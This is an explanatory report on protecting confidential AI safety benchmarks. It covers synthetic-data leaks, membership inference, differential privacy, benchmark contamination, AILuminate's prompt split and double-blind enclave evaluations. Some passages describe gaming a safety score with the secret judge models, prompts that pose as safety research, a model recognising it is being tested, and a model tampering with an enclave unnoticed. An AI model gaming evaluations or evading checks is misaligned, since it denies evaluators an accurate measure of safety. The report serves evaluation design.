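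In one test, a language model was trained on half of a set of financial documents full of invented personal details. Its synthetic documents contained 763 details that each belonged to a single source record. Of these, 492 matched records in the half used for training and 271 matched records in the other half. The model did leak training data, but counting all 763 matches would have greatly exaggerated the leak, because the model never saw the second half.

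### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the source data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a test set consists of conversations that a company flagged for signs of suicidal distress, anyone who can show that a person's conversation is in the set learns that the person may have been suicidal.

Membership inference can also reveal unknown values in a record. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attacker who knows all but one value in a person's record. The attacker tries each possible value and checks which completed record seems to have been in the confidential data.

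*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong attack of this kind on tables of personal data. The attacker creates 1,000 synthetic files from similar data, half with the target's record in the source and half without. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, then judges whether the source of the released file included the record. Success is usually measured by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random case with the record in the source higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

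The study compared this attack with a popular safeguard that takes much less computation, the distance to the closest record. A synthetic file passes if its records are no closer to the source records than a separate sample of real records is. In one experiment with US census data, every synthetic file passed, yet the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the 1,000 people in the source data, and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. With data from the 2011 census of England and Wales, 12% of the files from one generator failed a stricter version of the distance test, but the attack worked just as well on the files that passed.

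The distance test can miss a leak through a single value. In the US data, only one record gave "Holland-Netherlands" as the native country. When that record was in the source data, 92% of the synthetic files contained the value, and when it wasn't, none did. Finding the value in a synthetic file therefore revealed that this person was in the source data. The distance test gives all 15 columns equal weight, so a synthetic record can copy the revealing value and still be far from the original overall.

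A successful attack proves that there is a leak, but a failed one may just be too weak to find it. *CoRTeC* (2026) therefore includes a positive control, which presents real source records as synthetic and tests whether the attacks detect them. Three of the four attacks did so on both datasets. If an attack can't detect outright copying, its failure to find a leak is not evidence of privacy. Detecting copies is only a minimum requirement, and an attack that meets it may still miss subtler leaks.

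### Leaks in text written by language models

Rewriting each record with a language model is a common way to anonymize text, but it often fails. Amin and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash not to copy sentences or include personal information. In the Postings dataset, 121 unique personal details still matched the rewrites, and 116 of them came from the half of the dataset that the model had rewritten.

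Even a rewrite with no personal details can reveal its source. An attack that compared meanings had an AUC of 0.93 on comments by *New York Times* readers. One comment about Colombian football clubs and drug money was reworded enough that a search for copied phrases would not have connected it to the original, but the rewrite kept the same clubs and the same family of traffickers.

A generator that learns from the whole collection and then writes new texts leaves fainter traces. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured these traces with marker texts known as canaries. They wrote 1,000 canaries, added a random half to a collection of film reviews, trained a language model on the result and had it write new reviews. They then tried to tell from the new reviews alone which canaries had been in the training data.

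Counting pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic reviews was enough to tell, better than by guessing, whether a marker had been in the training data, with an AUC of up to 0.76. A human reader would not have noticed the leak, because the reviews seldom repeated more than a few words in a row from any marker. But each marker appeared 16 times in the training data, so a text that appears once would be harder to trace. Attackers who could query the trained model directly did far better, which is a good reason to release only the synthetic text.

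In the film reviews, the markers that were easiest to trace had an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. The model memorised very strange texts more strongly but almost never generated anything like them, so they left hardly any trace in its reviews. An evaluator who planted gibberish in a confidential set could therefore find no sign of it in the synthetic version and wrongly conclude that the synthetic version was private.

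### When a paraphrase gives away the test

Yang, Chiang and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem of paraphrased test items with *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword test items until a standard filter, which looks for identical runs of words, no longer detected them. They then trained 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals.

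| Test | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translation worked almost as well. A model trained on a Chinese version of MMLU scored 80.9% on the English original.

This was an extreme case, since the models went through the reworded MMLU test 16 times in training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic amount in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They wrote equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed 500 of them into 10,000 ordinary training examples. On the other half of the test, which the models had not seen in any form, three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the equivalents.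 Publishing disguised versions of some confidential items can therefore inflate scores on the items that stay secret.

The effect varies between tests. Reworded items barely raised scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Texts that resembled the test items without being equivalent to them produced no such gain on any of the three tests studied. A stand-in that only shares its subjects with the confidential set may therefore leak much less than one made of paraphrases. Developers can't easily remove equivalent items from their training data, since no standard filter caught more than 6.5% of those the researchers found. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that paraphrases also inflate scores on questions about images.

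One way to detect a leaked item is to compare a model's score on the original wording with its score on a paraphrase. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports that this comparison detects most models trained on the originals but none of those trained on paraphrases, which do relatively worse on the original wording. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on freshly written equivalents did reveal training on paraphrases, with a gap of 33 percentage points.

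Before releasing a synthetic set, an evaluator could apply the same idea by training a small model on the set and testing the model on both the confidential items and new items of the same kind. A larger gain on the confidential items would show that the synthetic set had leaked particular items, not just the type of question. But these experiments all used questions with correct answers, and none measured whether a model learns to refuse particular requests, as it might in a safety test.

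### What differential privacy guarantees

Attacks can only show that a synthetic set leaks. Differential privacy works from the other direction, by limiting in advance how much any record can affect what an evaluator releases. Let *M* be a random procedure that turns a confidential set into a synthetic one, and let *D* and *D*′ be two confidential sets that differ by a single record. *M* is differentially private with budget *ε* if, for every such pair and every group *S* of possible results,

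P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

If *ε* is 0, the two probabilities are the same, and the synthetic set reveals nothing about whether any record was in the source. A larger *ε* allows a single record to have a larger effect on the probabilities. Most practical versions also allow a very small probability, *δ*, that the guarantee fails.

The budget limits how confident an observer can become. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability *p* that someone's record was in the source and then sees the synthetic set. By Bayes' rule, the odds change by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^*ε*. The observer's new probability is therefore at most

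*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*ε*))

The table gives this limit for an observer who starts from even odds and for one who starts at 1%.

| Budget *ε* | Largest change in the odds | Limit starting from 50% | Limit starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

A privacy budget of 1 gives a meaningful guarantee. A budget of 8 formally allows an attacker near-certainty, although a real attacker may fall far short of that. Amin and colleagues generated financial documents with a budget of 10 and found 26 matching personal details, 15 from the source half and 11 from the unused half. That difference could easily be due to chance. A large budget can therefore offer real protection, but the evidence comes from particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed.

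### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as a record. In *SYNAPSE*, a system for sharing records of how AI agents use tools, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) define a record as one user request together with its labels. They point out that this does not protect a user who sends many requests or hide an organisation's overall mix of cases.

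Treating each prompt as a separate record, the obvious choice in a safety test, gives weak protection to a person who contributed many prompts. If ten prompts come from the same person, a privacy budget of 1 per prompt guarantees only a budget of 10 for that person, which is almost no formal protection. Treating all of a person's prompts as one record would solve this but would require more noise. Protecting each prompt separately also fails to protect a trick for getting past a model's safeguards if 20 prompts use it.

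Budgets also add up across releases. If an evaluator publishes a new synthetic version of the same confidential set every three months, each with a budget of 1, the total after a year is 4. An observer who started at even odds could then reach 98% confidence, compared with 73% after a single release.

### How much knowledge survives

Privacy noise can remove what a synthetic text was supposed to teach, even when the text still looks right. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContinuousBench*, using facts that could not have been in the models' training data. One collection described fictional creatures, and the other contained news published after the models were trained. Each had about 200,000 records, and each tested fact appeared in roughly 200 records or more. They generated synthetic versions with a 4-billion-parameter model, trained a fresh copy of the same model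 on each version and asked it questions.

| Training text | Correct answers, fictional creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy protection | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, *ε* = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, *ε* = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Even with a privacy budget of 100, which is far too large for a meaningful formal guarantee, the synthetic text lost most of the facts. A general similarity score barely reflected this loss. For the fictional creatures, it fell only from 0.83 without protection to 0.73 at a budget of 10, because the protected synthetic text still had the right style and subjects.

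The likely cause is private training, which caps each record's influence on the model and then adds random noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cap affects names and numbers most, because unfamiliar words would otherwise change the model most. A model trained privately on the original records, without synthetic text, did little better, so private training loses much of the knowledge before the model generates any text.

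The result without privacy protection is worrying because, if the facts had been steps in making a weapon, the synthetic text would have passed on nearly all of them. Differential privacy is not a reliable remedy, because it protects individual records. Liu and colleagues argue that a good private method should preserve any fact found in hundreds of independent records. Today's methods fall short of this and lose many such facts, but better methods would pass on more.

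An evaluator therefore has to check for dangerous knowledge directly. Experts can read the synthetic items, as they did for the public weapons-knowledge test WMDP. In a secure facility, staff could also repeat the *ContinuousBench* procedure by training a model on the synthetic set and testing whether the model gets better at dangerous tasks.

### The rare items

The most important items in a safety test are often the hardest to protect, because they tend to be unusual and unusual records tend to be the easiest to trace. In the earlier example, 20 disguised prompts out of 400 caused all of the model's failures. Yao and colleagues found that outliers in their tables were more likely to be vulnerable than randomly chosen records, though many ordinary records were vulnerable too. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, found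 a similar pattern in classifiers that detect harmful or distressed conversations. They attacked the borderline cases, where such classifiers are least certain. Among conversations flagged for distress, they identified 19% of those used in training while misidentifying 5% of the others as training data, which was 3.5 times the success rate of a standard attack. The study didn't involve synthetic text, but borderline conversations are also valuable test items because they show where a model's responses change.

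Privacy noise removes rare items first. In the news collection, training on private synthetic text beat no training only for facts that appeared in about 600 or more articles. Many safety tests have fewer than 600 items in total. A confidential set of 400 prompts could be too small for current private methods to reproduce even its common features in any detail.

The synthesis method determines whether the synthetic set loses confidentiality or difficulty. Rewriting each prompt keeps its disguise but exposes the original item. Sampling new prompts from a trained generator may leave out the strangest private prompts, which protects them but makes the test easier. Differential privacy makes this omission more likely. The trade-off is less serious for ordinary failures, which evaluators can roughly forecast from public conversations alone, such as those in WildChat.

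### Writing from a specification

A synthetic set written from a specification avoids most of these leaks. If the people writing it never see the confidential items, and the specification doesn't draw on them, the set has a privacy budget of 0. But whoever writes the specification has usually read the items, so the specification also needs checking for leaks.

The originals contain information that a public description lacks. Chakraborty and Gupta tested this on a search problem in which an agent has to find the right tool among 2,159, helped by example requests for each tool. One generator learned from past requests under differential privacy, with privacy budgets that included 4, and another wrote the same number of examples from the tools' public documentation alone. For tools with past requests, the first generator's examples put a correct tool in the top five 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points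 more often than the second generator's did. This result is more encouraging for differential privacy than that of *ContinuousBench*, probably because the search needed typical phrasing more than specific facts. However, language models wrote the "past" requests, so the advantage could be different with real users.

A mixture of the two approaches may be better still. In a later test, Chakraborty and Gupta combined the examples written from documentation with noisy counts of how often people had used each tool. The mixture beat the private generator on tools with past requests but did worse on tools without any.

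An evaluator could likewise write new prompts from a specification and publish noisy counts of how many confidential prompts fall into each category. Counts need little noise because each prompt changes only one count, by 1. With a privacy budget of 1, the standard method adds an error of about 1.4, so the published count for the 20 disguised prompts would typically be between 18 and 22. The rare category would keep nearly its true frequency, which a private text generator is unlikely to achieve with 400 prompts.

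Replacing confidential items with prompts generated from a description of their category works only if the evaluator has noticed the category and can describe it safely. If the description is precise enough to produce equally difficult prompts, attackers may also learn from it how to write them. The new prompts can be harmful even if the original items are left out, because a capable generator can supply dangerous details from its training.

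## Does a public set stay valid once developers can train on it?

A public set can agree almost perfectly with its confidential counterpart at release and still become misleading later, because developers can train on the public items and their models may then look safer on the public set than on the confidential one. In closely matched pairs of tests, researchers have found gaps ranging from almost nothing to nearly 10 percentage points. A gap of half a percentage point can be enough to cause a false pass, and many public sets are too small to detect a gap of that size. Evaluators therefore have to keep some confidential items to check the public set against and replace the public set from time to time.

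### How AILuminate divides its prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the MLCommons safety benchmark, which tests chatbots on 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Three contractors supplied most of the prompts. Half the prompts imitate naive users who ask outright for something harmful. The rest imitate users who know a little about AI safety and add a misleading context, for instance by claiming to be safety researchers.

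MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. The official set is secret and determines a model's grade, while the practice set is for developers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. But MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

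MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to watch for overfitting. It uses several AI models to judge whether a reply violates the rules, and doesn't reveal which models they are or how it combines their judgments. A developer with that information could use the same models to block exactly the replies that the benchmark would mark as violations, and could get a perfect score without having a safe model.

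MLCommons's rules bar developers from studying the topics in each hazard category and training a model to refuse questions about them selectively. Developers also may not advertise a result for a model whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from the version tested. A violation can lead to a permanent ban, but MLCommons relies partly on developers' declarations to detect violations.

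### Why a random split is the best case

Two random halves of the same pool differ only by chance. If a model's violation rate is 2%, its rates on two sets of 12,000 prompts will usually differ by less than 0.35 percentage points. This holds even for a new model that fails in ways no earlier model did. A synthetic set doesn't come with this guarantee, and developers can train on it just as easily.

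The guarantee applies only if both halves use the same scoring rule. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an offline practice test that uses an open scoring model, such as Llama Guard, and an online one that uses the secret scoring models. MLCommons expects the offline test to have broadly the same statistical performance as the official test in most circumstances, and calls the online test a very close approximation. But it doesn't appear to have published practice and official scores side by side, and developers can't publish online practice results under its name. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the scores agreed at first or whether they still do.

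The practice set's validity will probably weaken, because MLCommons offers the set to developers to use while improving their models' safety. If a model learns to handle particular practice prompts, its practice score will improve more than its official score, and comparing the two scores will reveal the gap.

But training can make both scores misleading without creating a gap between them. The two halves come from the same contractors, cover the same types of user and share a format, so a model that learns to recognise the style of the prompts will do better on both. In the reasoning-test experiment from the previous section, training on disguised versions of half the items raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points. If the same happened with AILuminate, the two scores would still be similar, but both would overstate how safely the model treats real users. Both scores would also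 rise if the training had made the model safer in general. To distinguish between these two explanations, an evaluator needs prompts from outside the pool.

### What paired tests have found

The best-known comparison of this kind used school arithmetic. By 2024, many researchers suspected that models had seen the answers to GSM8k, a public set of word problems, during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on GSM8k and GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets, so the new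 problems weren't simply harder.

Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k. The often-quoted figure of 13% comes from an earlier version of the paper. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

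The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers kept test items out of the training data, or because the models could solve new problems of this kind anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family to avoid a drop. That explanation is less reassuring for a safety test, because a more capable model will usually be better at unfamiliar arithmetic but not necessarily at refusing unfamiliar harmful requests.

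Scores on newer pairs of public and private sets often agree closely. Public and private scores have a correlation of 0.99 on *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, and *GIM* found no model with a visibly inflated public score. But a high correlation on a leaderboard doesn't guarantee that a developer's own practice results are accurate. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) describes small models that choose between fixed options. Public and private scores had a correlation of 0.98 across 208 entries on the leaderboard they entered, but the practice tests used to develop the models overestimated their private scores by 5.6 to 7.1 points. A new training method raised one model's practice score from 0.459 to 0.556, while its private score fell from 27.7 to 24.9. That fall could be due to chance, but the large gain in practice clearly didn't carry over to the private test.

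Scores on public and private items can also differ before anyone has trained on the public ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points. The average gap was about 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. The paper treats these gaps as an audit signal and doesn't claim they show contamination. With only 500 tasks in each half, one half could well be several points easier by chance. Evaluators should therefore measure the gap on release day, using models trained before the public items appeared, and look for changes from that baseline.

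Developers can overfit to a test even without seeing its answers if they get a score after every attempt. Entrants in Kaggle data science competitions see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking is based on private scores, which are calculated from hidden data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores usually improve together, but at worst the public scores became nearly perfect while the private ones barely improved. An online practice test with secret scoring could have the same weakness if developers can run it as often as they like.

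### A safety classifier that failed on new prompts

The largest gap in accuracy between published and new prompts in a safety test comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guardrail models. These models classify requests as safe or harmful before a chatbot answers them. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, a gap of 57 points. The paper also compares the 33.8% with an accuracy of 85.3%, but that comparison understates the gap because the 85.3% covers all 1,445 prompts, including the new ones.

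Young's study is good evidence that a high score on published prompts doesn't guarantee good results on other attacks, but it doesn't show that training on the published prompts caused the gap, because the new prompts were of a different kind. Many published prompts ask directly for something harmful, whereas the new ones often hide the purpose behind a business or research setting. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

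Some of the new prompts are also debatable tests. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. This could be the start of fraud or an ordinary question, so a classifier that allows it hasn't clearly made a mistake. GSM1k's gaps are far smaller, but it gives much better evidence about the effect of publication because its new problems closely matched the old ones.

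### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

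Their measure uses the best score, *s*₁, the fifth-best, *s*₅, and the standard error of the difference between them:

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with *n* items had only √*n*, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top scores on a 10,000-item test are 90% and 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the ordinary standard error, it would be practically zero. When the researchers switched to the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice, more so than the finding that older benchmarks and those with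 fewer items tend to be more saturated.

Contamination inflates scores and can occur with or without saturation. If every leading model has become safe enough to handle all the prompts, the test is saturated but its scores are accurate. If only one developer trains on the public prompts, the scores may spread further apart and be misleading.

For a release decision, contamination is a greater danger than saturation because it can produce a false pass. A saturated test can still show that a model's violation rate is below a limit, but saturation makes a stand-in harder to check. When all the reference models have violation rates near zero on both sets, their ranking depends mostly on chance, so a low rank correlation is weak evidence that the sets disagree.

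### How small a gap can an audit detect?

Suppose an evaluator checks for contamination by comparing a model's violation rate on AILuminate's 1,200 freely downloadable prompts with its rate on the 12,000 official ones. If the true rate is 2% on both, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/1,200 + 1/12,000)) = 0.0042

or 0.42 percentage points. Chance alone will therefore often produce gaps of up to about 0.8 points. The table shows how likely the audit is to find a statistically significant gap, at the usual 5% level, if training has lowered the rate on the public prompts and left the confidential rate at 2%. The last column assumes that the public set has 12,000 prompts too.

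| Public rate after training | Gap, in points | Chance of detection, 1,200 public prompts | Chance of detection, 12,000 public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.3 | 9% | 41% |
| 1.4% | 0.6 | 27% | 95% |
| 1.2% | 0.8 | 48% | Over 99% |
| 1.0% | 1.0 | 73% | Over 99% |

The second row matters most if the release limit is 1.5%, as in the earlier example of a false pass. Training that lowers the public rate from 2% to 1.4% gets the model under the limit, and an audit with 1,200 public prompts would miss the gap nearly three times out of four.

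Adding more confidential prompts would barely reduce the noise, because most of it comes from the small public set. Even with unlimited confidential prompts, chance could still produce gaps of almost 0.8 points. Auditing a single hazard category is even harder because, if the public tenth is spread evenly across categories, each category has only 100 public prompts.

An audit that finds no gap between the public and confidential sets doesn't establish that they still agree; that would take an equivalence test. Both checks require confidential items, so publishing a stand-in reduces how often evaluators need the confidential set but doesn't let them discard it.

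Each audit also exposes the confidential items to the company that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on these problems, but kept a few finished ones entirely private as a precaution. A safety evaluator could do the same with part of the confidential set. If a model later did better on the items in regular use than on the private ones, the regular items had probably leaked.

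### Expiry dates and rotation

Evaluators can limit the damage by deciding in advance when a set will expire. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models of different origins scored 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps its face recognition test data secret even after an evaluation is over, according to Truong and colleagues. A safety evaluator would have to keep weapons questions and private conversations secret too, because they don't become harmless with age.

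In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose ArxivRoll, a system that automatically builds a new private test from recent scientific papers every six months. Evaluators use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired. Others can then check the results, and training on the old items gives no direct advantage on the next test.

ArxivRoll also tries to measure how much public scores exaggerate a model's ability. It uses the formula 2(*P* − *C*)/(*P* + *C*), where *P* is the public score and *C* is the private score in the same field. A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. But the private tests use unusual tasks, such as putting shuffled sentences back in order, so a model that had never seen the public test could get the same result just because the private one is harder. The measure would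 be more convincing with closely matched public and private tests, like GSM8k and GSM1k.

Test items can also go out of date even when nobody trains on them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on 500 secret questions about Thai law and releases a similar set for public use. An earlier benchmark by the same team used the law as it stood in 2024, and 2.3% of its legal citations were outdated two years later. Secrecy can't prevent this, so a confidential safety test could similarly rely on old attack methods, and a stand-in that agreed with it perfectly would be just as dated.

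MLCommons plans to replace prompts in its AILuminate benchmark when measurements show that they have become less useful, for example because they no longer distinguish between models or because their results have become closely correlated. Its *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) acknowledges that AILuminate "will still degrade over time", although an outside assessment of 26 benchmarks gave it 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5. After each change, the system will recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and specify new prompts to fill any gaps. This should keep the test's overall difficulty steadier than simply adding new prompts would.

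Rotating a synthetic stand-in takes more work than rotating prompts from a common pool. The evaluator has to compare each new version with the confidential set again, because the generator may have made it easier or harder. Each version derived from the confidential items can also reveal more about them. A fixed expiry date is still a useful backstop, because a contaminated set could stay in use for years if the evaluator retired it only after an audit detected a gap.

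## How can outsiders check results if the test stays confidential?

An independent evaluator can run a confidential test on a company's model inside sealed hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The test's owner can also publish its design, along with evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to. Both approaches give the public better reasons to believe a score and may remove the need for a synthetic replacement. But neither gives outsiders any test items to study or a test they can run themselves.

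### The double-blind pilot

When an outside organisation tests a company's proprietary model, one side usually has to take a risk. If the evaluator sends its prompts to the company's servers, the company could log them. If the company hands over the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), someone could steal or copy them.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that avoided both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the evaluation nonprofit AVERI, and OpenMined, the nonprofit whose PySyft software coordinated the test.

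AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the AILuminate reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

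An earlier trial of the technology involved no real secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how, in 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

### How a secure enclave keeps both secrets

The owner of an ordinary cloud computer can read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, guards against both.

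The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud company that physically removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

To prove which program is running, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs these fingerprints with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed report, called an attestation, lets a user check that the chip is genuine and that the fingerprints match the software the user has agreed to trust. If the software is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can rebuild it and confirm which software each fingerprint matches.

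This isn't enough for a double-blind test, because the approved software could send the prompts to the developer. The two sides could read each other's code to rule this out, but the code that runs a proprietary model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may also want to hide its methods. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. This works because even secret code consists of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and these operations can't send anything out of the enclave.

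A full evaluation then has five steps:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. Each side uploads its code and its secret files, which are the model or the prompts.
4. Each side reviews the other's partly redacted code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

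### Where the pilot fell short

The pilot did not fully follow this design. Removing all of Google's proprietary operations from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

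These gaps matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model being tested. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. The pilot therefore protects well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but less well against a developer determined to see them.

Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system for running AI on private messages inside enclaves. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protection. Meta's system is different from the pilot's, but the result is a good reason to have outside experts audit an enclave before trusting it with weapons questions.

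The extra computation should be small. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, although that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Most of the work went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single graphics chip and one of Google's smaller models, while the largest models would need many linked chips.

The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or the model's violation rate, so the public can learn from the pilot that the method works, but not how safe the model is. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them outside the enclave. The attestation therefore supports the claim that the replies came from the approved software, but the public would have to trust AVERI for the grades.

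An enclave also can't show that a test measures the right thing. The prompts may be too easy, the scoring rule may be wrong, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. AI agents are harder to test in an enclave because they often need to search the web, and an enclave has to block outgoing messages. The evaluator would have to simulate the agent's tools inside the enclave.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make it safer to test a highly capable model, because if the model tampered with its surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the test would stop. But they also say that the chip measures software as it loads, and warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that gained similar access might also go unnoticed.

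### Do evaluators need privacy as much as developers do?

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that research on outside testing has concentrated on protecting developers and neglected evaluators. They define the problem with sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let *P*_E and *R*_M be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

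*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to withhold. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do, while the developer may ask to see the test questions before accepting a bad result.

Bucknall and colleagues say evaluators have reason to hide their work to prevent contamination, contain dangerous content and stop developers from optimising for a known scoring method. Evaluators may also be unwilling to run some tests if they can't keep them private. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, because the fully private questions would have had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

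Secrecy could also let a developer mislead evaluators by submitting one version of a model for testing and releasing another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. But the public would still need a way to verify that the identifier belongs to the model in use.

One objection is that a developer needs some of the evaluator's information to make its model safer. If Google learns only that its model failed 3% of a set of hidden prompts, it can't tell which behaviour to correct, or whether the prompts are faulty. A practice set such as AILuminate's can help Google identify the behaviour, but not check the hidden prompts for faults.

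Evaluators also make mistakes, and greater privacy makes these harder to find. This is a strong argument against hiding a test from everyone, but a weaker one against hiding it only from the developer, because the evaluator could let a second organisation with no connection to the developer examine the items and regrade a sample of the replies.

### Publishing the design but not the items

Truong and colleagues recommend making a test's design public and keeping its content private, partly on the basis of economic models of incentives. A developer that knows fraud prompts make up 90% of a safety grade and self-harm prompts 10% has a reason to work mostly on fraud. If it knows only that one of the two categories will count for 90%, it has to work on both.

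Such uncertainty can produce better results than full openness, for instance if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can work better under other assumptions, especially if developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

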